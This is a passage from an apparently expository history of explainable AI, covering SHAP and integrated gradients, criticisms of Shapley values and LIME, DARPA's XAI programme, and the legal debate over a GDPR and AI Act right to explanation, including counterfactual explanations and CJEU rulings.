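Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP on people with two puzzles. In one, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. Thirty people divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the other, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly and won $5, because the prize depended only on the best score. Fifty-two people divided the prize among the men. The Shapley values are 1 and 1 for the symptoms and $3, $2 and $0 for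 the men. People's most common answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that SHAP's way of sharing credit is plausible to people who already fully understand a simple model. The experiments didn't test whether SHAP helps people understand a model they can't follow.

### Exact values for trees

Kernel SHAP was still slow for explaining a whole data set. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact SHAP values without sampling. It also works on random forests and boosted trees, which were among the most popular models for tables of data. One of their examples was a set of 10,745 visits by patients with chronic kidney disease, described by 333 features. They estimated that methods that only run the model on altered inputs would have taken almost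 two days of computing time to explain the model's predictions, and more than three years to measure how pairs of features interacted.

With this speed, analysts could explain every prediction and combine the results to describe the whole model. Lundberg and colleagues used these combined explanations to find rare but serious risk factors for death, and to monitor a hospital's model for features that were making its predictions worse over time. They released TreeExplainer as software, and many of the main packages for training tree models included it, so analysts could get Shapley values from the same package that had trained the model, without knowing game theory.

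### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used axioms to design an explanation method for neural networks because they found experimental tests of such methods unconvincing. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels changes a prediction less than expected, the cause may be the explanation method, the model, or the unnatural images that the deletion creates.

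Their first axiom, sensitivity, applies when an input is compared with a baseline, such as a black image. If the two differ in only one feature and the network's predictions for them differ, that feature must get some credit. The ordinary gradient can break this rule. Suppose a network's output equals *x* until *x* reaches 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so *x* gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 at a baseline of *x* = 0. The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires the same attributions for any two networks that always give the same outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation breaks this axiom because its attributions depend on how the calculation is divided among a network's units.

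Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms by adding up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input *x*:

IG<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) · ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x<sub>i</sub> dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline. Averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points is usually accurate enough, so the method is practical for photographs.

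Integrated gradients doesn't always agree with the Shapley value. If a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the input is 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 and 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that the choice between the two answers was somewhat subjective, but argued that their method was the only one of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and give four sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely within a class of methods.

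The choice of baseline also affects the result. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero credit, even if the network recognised a black object. But the method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a fault in a network that predicted the behaviour of molecules. Several atoms received identical attributions although they had different neighbours, because the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

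### Unrealistic inputs and unused features

Both LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, some of which could never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but an algorithm that hides the third feature will replace the 6 with other values. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its outputs for them still affect the explanation. Someone can exploit this by building a model that behaves well on the artificial inputs and badly on real ones.

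One reply is to average only over values that are realistic given the features already known. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with this kind of average, called a conditional expectation, but it is hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP treats the features as independent.

The conditional version also has a problem, which is that it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with two yes-or-no features that are always equal. Each is 1 half the time, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. Suppose both are 1. Before either is known, the expected output is 1/2. Learning the second feature before the first raises this by 1/2, to 1, because the first must also be 1. Learning it after the first changes nothing. The second feature's Shapley value is the average of 1/2 and 0, which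 is 1/4, the same as the first feature's.

Janzing and colleagues argued that explaining a program means asking what happens when someone changes its inputs, regardless of which values usually occur together. The remaining features should therefore vary as they normally do, whatever the values of the known ones. A feature the program does not use then gets a score of 0. Kernel SHAP already did this as a shortcut, which they considered better than the definition it was meant to approximate. They noted that SHAP's developers later changed TreeExplainer accordingly.

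Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a model of how diabetes progresses. The model used only three of ten features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this that a model used a forbidden feature. If each of a patient's feature values is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, and all the features get equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that the proof of uniqueness means little when there are so many ways to set up the calculation. They preferred to replace the values of hidden features with those from a single baseline input, which restores a proper uniqueness result but requires someone to choose the baseline.

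Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the purpose. In a loan example, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the version that ignores correlations. In a medical example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional version found more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out because it used similar ones instead.

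This is a good answer to the charge that Shapley values are useless when features are correlated, but it requires users to know which question they are asking. Kumar and colleagues thought that both versions had serious problems. They also showed that some problems remain even when features are independent. If a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one value is far larger than the others. A positive Shapley value also doesn't guarantee that raising the feature will raise the score. For the model 2 − (x − 1)², with *x* normally distributed around 0, a person at *x* = 1 gets a contribution of +2 but already has the highest possible score.

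LIME does better on features the model doesn't use. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that on tabular data, LIME gives these features a weight of zero, apart from noise from random sampling.

### Unstable explanations

Running LIME twice on the same prediction can produce two different explanations. *OptiLIME* (2020) traces this mainly to the random choice of altered copies of the input. Using more copies reduces the variation but takes longer. TreeExplainer avoids the problem for tree models by not sampling.

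Using more copies doesn't help with choosing the width. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data and found that the software used a width of 0.75 for tables, with no stated reason. Raising the width to 100 changed the order of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 reduced all their weights to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved a somewhat reassuring result in *Explaining the Explainer*, that LIME's weights for a linear model are proportional to the gradient, but they also found that badly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features.

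Explanations can also differ sharply between two almost identical cases. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched the cases near each test case for the one whose explanation differed most. On several standard data sets, they found close neighbours with very different LIME or SHAP explanations. When they added faint noise to a handwritten digit, the network's prediction barely changed, but LIME's explanation changed a great deal. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than gradient-based methods.

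Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised the main counterargument themselves. If the model treats two similar cases differently, a faithful explanation should differ too, and an engineer looking for faults would want to see the difference. They thought stability mattered more to someone trying to learn about the world from the model. Later mathematical work partly supports the counterargument. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that the smoother a model is, the less its exact SHAP values can differ between neighbouring cases. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a similar limit for a variant of LIME, but the limit weakens as the altered copies get closer to the original, so more local explanations may be less stable.

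### Use in 2025 and 2026

Both methods stayed in use despite these objections. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME and SHAP as among the most widely used explanation techniques in real applications, but criticises both as unstable. Not everyone who used them understood them well. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists over-trusted SHAP's software.

By 2025 some researchers were choosing other tools. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) combines explanations from several models but leaves out LIME and SHAP because both scored below the study's stability threshold on data about bank customers and home loans. DeepLIFT scored much higher. Researchers still used SHAP to check whether models treat groups of people equally. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies its software to US census data and calculates both versions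 of the Shapley value, because researchers still disagree about which is correct.

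## 2016 to 2021: the DARPA explainable AI programme

In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, issued a call for research proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It offered to fund four years of work on making machine learning understandable to the people who depend on it. The call cited LIME, which was then six months old. DARPA had a record of backing technologies early. It had launched a project that led to voice assistants such as Siri, and a 2004 competition for self-driving cars, according to TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019).

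### Knowing when to rely on a system

DARPA saw the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Older programs such as MYCIN could print their reasoning steps, but they were expensive to build and failed too easily in real conditions. The methods that replaced them, including support vector machines, random forests and neural networks, worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA expected to use such methods in autonomous systems that people would have to work alongside.

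The DARPA programme was designed for two kinds of user. One was an intelligence analyst whose software searches video, images and other data and recommends items to investigate. The analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue, because many are false alarms and the software can become less accurate as the data change. The other was an operator who tests an autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides which missions to use it for. Those missions often differ from the ones its designers planned for.

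Both of these people needed to know when to rely on the model. Unlike Zeiler and Fergus, who had redesigned AlexNet, they would not be changing it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation to possible applicants, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), expressed this need as six questions that a user might ask a system. LIME and heatmaps are meant to answer one of them, "Why did you do that?" An explanation of one prediction does little to answer two of the others, "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

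DARPA defines explainable AI broadly, as AI systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). A heatmap for a single photograph meets at most the first condition. Gunning and Aha add that DARPA preferred "explainable" to terms like "interpretable" and "transparent" because it wanted effective explanations and was interested in the psychology behind them.

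In its call, DARPA suggested three technical strategies. Researchers could alter neural networks so that they learned more explainable features, and DARPA cited Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet as a small step towards this. They could improve models that people can read, such as the rule lists that Rudin and others were developing. Finally, they could experiment on any model from outside and infer an approximate explanation, as LIME does. DARPA wanted all three because it assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, and hoped to give future developers a range of compromises. The chart that Rudin criticised illustrated this assumption, and Gunning labelled its explainability axis "notional" in his slides.

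### Eleven teams and a separate group of psychologists

Gunning told applicants to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose 11, so at those rates the development work would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, valued its contract at close to $8 million, the top of the range for a single team over that period. DARPA wanted each team to combine machine learning with research on how people use computers, and to build the model and the screen used to explain it together.

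Work began in May 2017. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems and three on both. For the first 18 months, they could test their systems on problems they chose. Under the original plan, they would all use common problems set by the Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, for the remaining 30 months.

A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, the firm MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University, studied explanation itself. Shane Mueller of Michigan Tech received $808,450 for four years' work, according to the university's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017). DARPA asked the team to summarise psychological theories of explanation, advise the developers and the evaluator, and turn the theories into a computer model that could predict how well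 an explanation would work.

The summary became the 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues of what makes a good explanation. Clancey, who had found the gaps in MYCIN's rules when he tried to teach from them, was a co-author. The review includes a long history of expert systems and tutoring programs, whose builders had faced many of the same problems as XAI researchers. They had learned that users need to know both how a system works in general and why it made a particular decision, that a user's goals change during a session, and that people misunderstand explanations and need a way to ask again. Some users had ignored a program's advice because they preferred to pursue their own goals.

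Mueller and colleagues also wanted AI researchers to report their experiments as fully as psychologists do, including who took part, what instructions they received and what the control group did. They recommended evaluating the person and the AI system together rather than separately. They warned that participants have to explain the system to themselves, whatever the researchers show them. A group given no explanations may therefore still work some out, which makes the benefit of the researchers' explanations harder to detect.

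### Three of the systems

Charles River's system, CAMEL, tested which concepts caused a model's outputs. It first searched the inside of a trained model for signs of concepts that a user had defined. It then ran experiments, including or removing each concept and recording how the output changed. From the results it built a second model of these causes, and it presented the relevant part to the user as a short narrative. The team tried this on a network that detects pedestrians and on an agent that plays the Atari game *Amidar*. The team later reported that people formed wildly wrong ideas of how an AI system worked and were slow to give them up, and that many game-playing agents with high scores were too brittle to explain well.

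A team at Rutgers University explained a model by showing users examples from its training data. The team's method, Bayesian teaching, treats the user as a learner who draws conclusions from examples, and selects the few most likely to lead that learner to the model's conclusion. They worked with GE Healthcare to apply the method to a model that detects collapsed lungs. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that radiologists who saw the examples could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is good evidence that the radiologists had learned how the model behaved, including some of its mistakes, but it doesn't show that they made better diagnoses.

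Oregon State University worked on agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agents played a strategy game that the team had built for the research. In one study, the researchers compared four combinations of heatmaps and charts of the agent's expected rewards. Some combinations had clear strengths, but none was best overall. The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game, so they built another agent with one and compared how well people understood explanations of the two.

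### Judging an explanation by what the user does

Gunning and Aha admitted that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but insisted that the test of an explanation is how far it helps a person. The evaluation design had four conditions:

| Condition | System | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| With explanation | The team's explainable system | For every decision or action |
| Partial explanation | The same system | Some parts left out |
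| Without explanation | The same system | None |
| Control | A leading system that cannot explain itself | None |

Users worked with the same explainable system with and without its explanations, so a difference in their results should come from the explanations, not from a more accurate model. Researchers could use the partial condition to find which part of an explanation mattered, and the control to check whether making the system explainable had reduced its accuracy.

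The evaluator's first categories were the explanation itself, checked against a list of criteria, and the user's satisfaction with it. The next was the user's *mental model*, their own idea of how the system works, which researchers could test by asking users to predict what the system would do in a new situation. The last two were performance on the task and appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell when to follow the system's advice and when to ignore it. DARPA's call had also offered "extra credit" for explanations that let users correct the system's errors, though DARPA thought this was beyond most methods at the time.

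An invented example shows why the evaluator needed more than a measure of trust. An analyst receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, the analyst accepts 70 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, making 80 correct decisions. With explanations, the analyst trusts the system more and accepts 96 recommendations instead of 80, but still makes only 80 correct decisions, accepting 78 of the right ones and rejecting 2 of the wrong ones.

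Few inventors of explanation methods had run experiments on people, so DARPA greatly changed how researchers judged explanations when it made such experiments part of the work it funded. But none of the five categories measured faithfulness directly. An explanation could help users make good decisions while misdescribing what the model had computed. DARPA's call had even suggested that teams might use storytelling techniques to "rationalize" a system's reasoning in a plausible way. A misleading explanation should eventually lead users to predict the system's behaviour badly, so testing their predictions offers some protection, but only in the situations tested.

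### What the programme found

About 12,700 people took part in the teams' studies. A researcher supervised about 1,900 of them, and the rest took part on their own, for example through Mechanical Turk. Turek, who took over the programme from Gunning in 2019, lists the main lessons. Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the user to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. They could make performance worse if they took too much mental effort to interpret. The results could change over time, so a single short session may be a poor guide to long-term use.

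These lessons are plausible, but Turek's slides give no effect sizes, and the programme could not rank its methods against one another. Its managers had dropped the plan for common test problems because they thought it more valuable to explore many different subjects. The Naval Research Laboratory instead developed a system for scoring the design of each team's user study, including the choice of task, participants and analysis. The scoring probably improved the experiments, but it could not show whether CAMEL or Bayesian teaching helped users more.

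Preference is also weak evidence of usefulness. In a test outside the programme, LIME, SHAP and a third method did not improve fraud analysts' decisions, according to AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023).

The programme produced some evidence against its assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation method called Guided Zoom to check a network's answers. It finds the part of a photograph that supports each likely answer and compares it with the evidence the network relied on for that answer in training. If they don't match, the method can change the answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are modest, and they come from adding a checking step to a black box, so they don't show whether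 a readable model could be as accurate.

Another Berkeley project let people give advice to a self-driving system as written rules. Turek reports that this improved safety and raised users' trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. This suggests that users value being able to change a system's behaviour.

The psychologists did not produce the computer model that DARPA had asked for, a goal the managers conceded had been too ambitious. The team did produce descriptions of how explaining works, which the evaluator used to plan the studies. In 2023, members of the team criticised the view behind the early work that a system delivers an explanation and the user absorbs it. They argued that people build their own explanations by exploring a system, testing its limits and asking what it would have done in a different case. A display that always shows reasons may hinder users, because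 people mostly want an explanation when something surprises them.

By 2021 the managers had concluded that there was no universal solution. The 2016 call had focused on end users, but Turek's account also includes developers, who need technical detail to improve a system, and regulators, who need to check that its decisions meet the rules. The managers still considered the work on measuring explanations unfinished. They collected the programme's code, papers and reports in a public toolkit, XAITK.

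### How outsiders read it

In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 50 other surveys, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) treat the programme as a milestone. In their reading, it aimed to make accurate models explainable and to put the user at the centre, and the second goal required help from psychology and the social sciences. They found the review by Mueller and colleagues very detailed, but thought its broad scope made it more suitable for researchers than for beginners or practitioners.

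Other researchers were slow to adopt the programme's standard. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) observed that XAI developers still rarely measured how well a person and an AI system performed together on real decisions. The programme's definition spread more easily, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) still uses it. The paper cites the user studies' finding that people prefer systems with explanations, but not the conditions under which explanations improved their work. It also cites the programme to support the view that readable models are less accurate. DARPA had assumed this at the start, but its own teams had partly called it into question.

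## 2016 to 2018: European data protection law and the "right to explanation"

In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on how organisations collect and use personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Some of its provisions cover decisions made by software. Researchers, journalists and government bodies soon claimed that these provisions gave people a "right to explanation", and lawyers argued for years about whether they did. Explanations were now meant for the people affected by a decision, mainly so that they could contest it. Unlike DARPA's analysts and operators, someone whose loan application is rejected by a bank's software cannot choose when to rely on the system and may never see it.

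In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) explained why the GDPR should matter to machine learning researchers. A 1995 directive had already restricted automated decisions, but each country had to write it into national law and set its own fines. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, and to companies anywhere that process EU residents' data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

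### What the GDPR says about automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must provide safeguards.

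| Provision | What the person gets | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | Safeguards, including at least human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision | Yes |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences | Yes |
| Article 15 | The same information, on request | Yes |
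| Recital 71 | Safeguards like those in Article 22, plus "an explanation of the decision reached" | No |

The dispute arose because the GDPR mentions an explanation only in a recital, the part of an EU law that sets out its aims and background. The binding articles use the vaguer phrase "meaningful information".

### The dispute over the right

Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the law would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Their legal argument was short. It first rested on Recital 71 and, in a later version, on Articles 13 and 14, according to *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017).

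For Goodman and Flaxman, an adequate explanation would at least show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that someone could find out whether belonging to a minority affected their chance of a loan. They simulated a lender whose customers all had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender approved people only if the lower end of the margin of error around their predicted chance of repaying was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, the lender refused all of them, because it had less data about them and its predictions were less certain. Goodman and Flaxman concluded that people need intelligible explanations to see how discrimination arises. However, an explanation of one refusal might not reveal this pattern, and statistics on many decisions would reveal it more reliably.

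Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. A credit agency can describe the kinds of data it uses before it scores anyone. Only afterwards can it tell a particular customer how it weighted her data to reach her score. They argued that the GDPR required only the general description:

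1. Article 22 lists safeguards, and an explanation is not among them. Recital 71 cannot fill the gap, because the EU's highest court had ruled that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot be one.
2. The omission looks deliberate. In 2013 a European Parliament committee proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding article, but the negotiators left it in the recital.
3. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to inform people before any decision, when nobody can yet give the reasons for it.
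4. People can make a request under Article 15 after a decision, but its wording is the same, and the phrase "envisaged consequences" looks to the future. Member states had mostly interpreted a similar right in the 1995 directive as covering only the general workings of a system.

Wachter and colleagues said the law gave people only a "right to be informed", and warned that an organisation might escape Article 22 by giving a human a trivial part in the decision. Edwards and Veale shared their doubts in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), calling the provisions a "strange mishmash" that different countries might interpret differently.

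Selbst and Powles replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person concerned, who probably has no technical training, and should be judged by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They opposed rigid rules about the form of an explanation, such as a compulsory list of the main factors, because these might rule out useful models that people could explain another way.

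Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining one of its decisions. A trained model normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so anyone who has a complete description of it and a person's data can work out that person's result. This is plainly true of a short list of rules. But neither side thought that the GDPR required a complete description, and with a partial one the distinction still matters. A bank could list the features its model uses without telling an applicant which of them led to her refusal. Selbst and Powles doubted that such a list would count as much of an explanation. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how much information is "meaningful", which only a court could settle.

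Europe's data protection authorities published guidelines in the meantime. They told organisations to find simple ways of giving people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, and said this need not include the full algorithm. They rejected token human involvement as a way around Article 22. On the right to explanation, they leaned towards the view of Wachter and colleagues, saying that Article 15 concerned the envisaged consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision".

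### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the right existed, but they still thought that organisations should explain their decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they and Russell argued that an explanation could help someone understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time, and that none of these required knowledge of the model's internal logic. They proposed telling a rejected applicant something like "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

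This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. The closest earlier work in machine learning was a 2013 method by Martens and Provost, which looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page "adult".

To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the trained model's weights fixed and changes the input. If *x* is the person's data, *f* the model and y′ the desired output, the program looks for the altered data x′ that minimise

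λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the person's real data. The program repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measured distance by

d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>,

where MAD<sub>k</sub>, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people's values for feature *k* from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people vary a lot on that feature.

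Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income and 2.5 points for every year in the current job, and offers a loan at 50 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for two years gets 30 + 5 = 35. The median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and three years for time in the job. She could gain the missing 15 points in either of these ways:

- An extra £15,000 of income, at a distance of 15,000/10,000 = 1.5.
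- Six more years in the job, at a distance of 6/3 = 2.

The extra income is closer, so the program reports that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. It approaches this figure as λ increases, stopping at £40,000 (which gives only 45 points) with λ = 0.01 and at £44,500 with λ = 0.1.

Combining the two changes would give a distance between 1.5 and 2, so it would never be shorter than changing income alone. Wachter and colleagues chose this distance measure partly because it tends to change few features, which makes the result easier to read. If the program squared the scaled differences before adding them, it would recommend about £9,600 more income and two more years in the job.

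They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even this network had 941 weights. The program looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With a simple squared distance, it gave some students a fractional or negative race. When the researchers allowed only the two valid values for race, it raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. The distance described above gave more sensible answers. For one black student, the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

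That result is direct evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it gives only one of the possible ways to change the decision.

Counterfactuals are easier to check than LIME's explanations, which approximate the model. Anyone with access to the model can run it on the altered data and see whether the statement is true. An organisation can also give counterfactuals without publishing its algorithm or other people's data, which made the proposal attractive to companies with trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to provide counterfactuals for favourable as well as unfavourable decisions, even when a human had taken part in the decision. They offered examples but no experiments to show that people would find the statements useful.

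### Too many answers, and changes nobody can make

Most decisions have many counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to report. In the loan example, either £15,000 more income or six more years in the job is a correct answer. The closest counterfactual may not be the most useful, and which one is closest depends on how the designer compares pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended giving several varied counterfactuals. This would help, but a long list is harder to use, and an organisation that wrote its own list could leave out embarrassing reasons.

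A counterfactual may also depend on a change that a person cannot make, such as a change of race, or does not know how to make. One of the other examples gave the risk score that a woman at risk of diabetes would have if her insulin level were 154.3, but did not explain how she could reach that level. Wachter and colleagues suggested taking into account whether a person can change a feature. But the best counterfactual depends on its purpose. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs to know about things she can change, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know whether her race or sex affected the decision.

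Features can also change together, although the method treats them as independent. If the applicant in the loan example moved to a new job that paid £45,000, her years in the current job would fall to zero and she would have 45 points, still too few for the loan. Wachter and colleagues defended treating features as independent as reasonable for finding mistakes in a person's data, since one wrong entry need not affect another, and thought it unrealistic to expect organisations to build accurate causal models. Their defence is more convincing when the applicant wants to contest a decision than when she is planning a future application. The lender can also replace its model before she applies again.

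The method is much less useful for photographs. Researchers already used almost the same search to find *adversarial perturbations*, changes to an image that people can barely see but that make a network give a different answer. These are the closest counterfactuals, but a list of a few hundred imperceptible pixel changes wouldn't explain the network's answer to anyone. Wachter and colleagues thought researchers had to learn how to keep the altered images realistic before the method could work for images.

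### The Court of Justice decides

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the legal dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her credit standing as insufficient. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy as a reason not to say more. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

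An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, and another court, in Vienna, had to decide exactly what the company must disclose to her. The Vienna court's expert recommended disclosing the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

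The CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. For automated decisions, the main purpose of that right is to let people express their view and contest the decision. An organisation must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

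This is close to the position of Selbst and Powles, who had also found the right in Article 15 and judged an explanation by what it let the person do. The Court used Recital 71, which is not binding, to interpret the article. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had accepted that later court decisions might establish a right to explanation, but the ruling went against their narrow interpretation of Article 15.

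The Court also gave some support to counterfactual explanations. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, but left that decision to the Vienna court. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court likewise said only that this could be appropriate.

Because of the words "actually applied", the law requires an explanation to be faithful, and a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough. But a person who receives a short explanation usually cannot test it against the model. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that Austria could not make a general rule excluding trade secrets from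 the right of access.

An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), addressed the argument a credit agency could make that it only calculates a score and that the bank or phone company makes the decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract.

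### The AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains its own right to explanation in Article 86. The right covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for organisations that use such systems. Annex III includes systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, so its purchase contract may need to require the developer to supply the necessary information.

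An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the amendment delays only particular duties and types of system.

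The date that governs Article 86 is less certain. The article could already apply under the general date, because it gives a right to the affected person. It could also start in December 2027 with the postponed rules, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The GDPR's right does not depend on either date. The European Commission has proposed separate changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

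## 2016 to 2020: defining interpretability and testing it on people

Lawyers argued over "meaningful information" because the GDPR does not define it. Machine learning researchers had a similar problem with "interpretability", the word most of them used for the quality they wanted in a model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers routinely called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He thought the word was too vague to support such claims, because researchers had no shared definition and were using it for several different ideas.

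### One word for several ideas

Measures such as accuracy can be calculated from just a model's predictions and the right answers. Lipton reasoned that anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something these measures leave out. For example, a company that uses software to choose job applicants wants productive staff but also has to hire legally and ethically, and those requirements are hard to write into a formula for a program to maximise.

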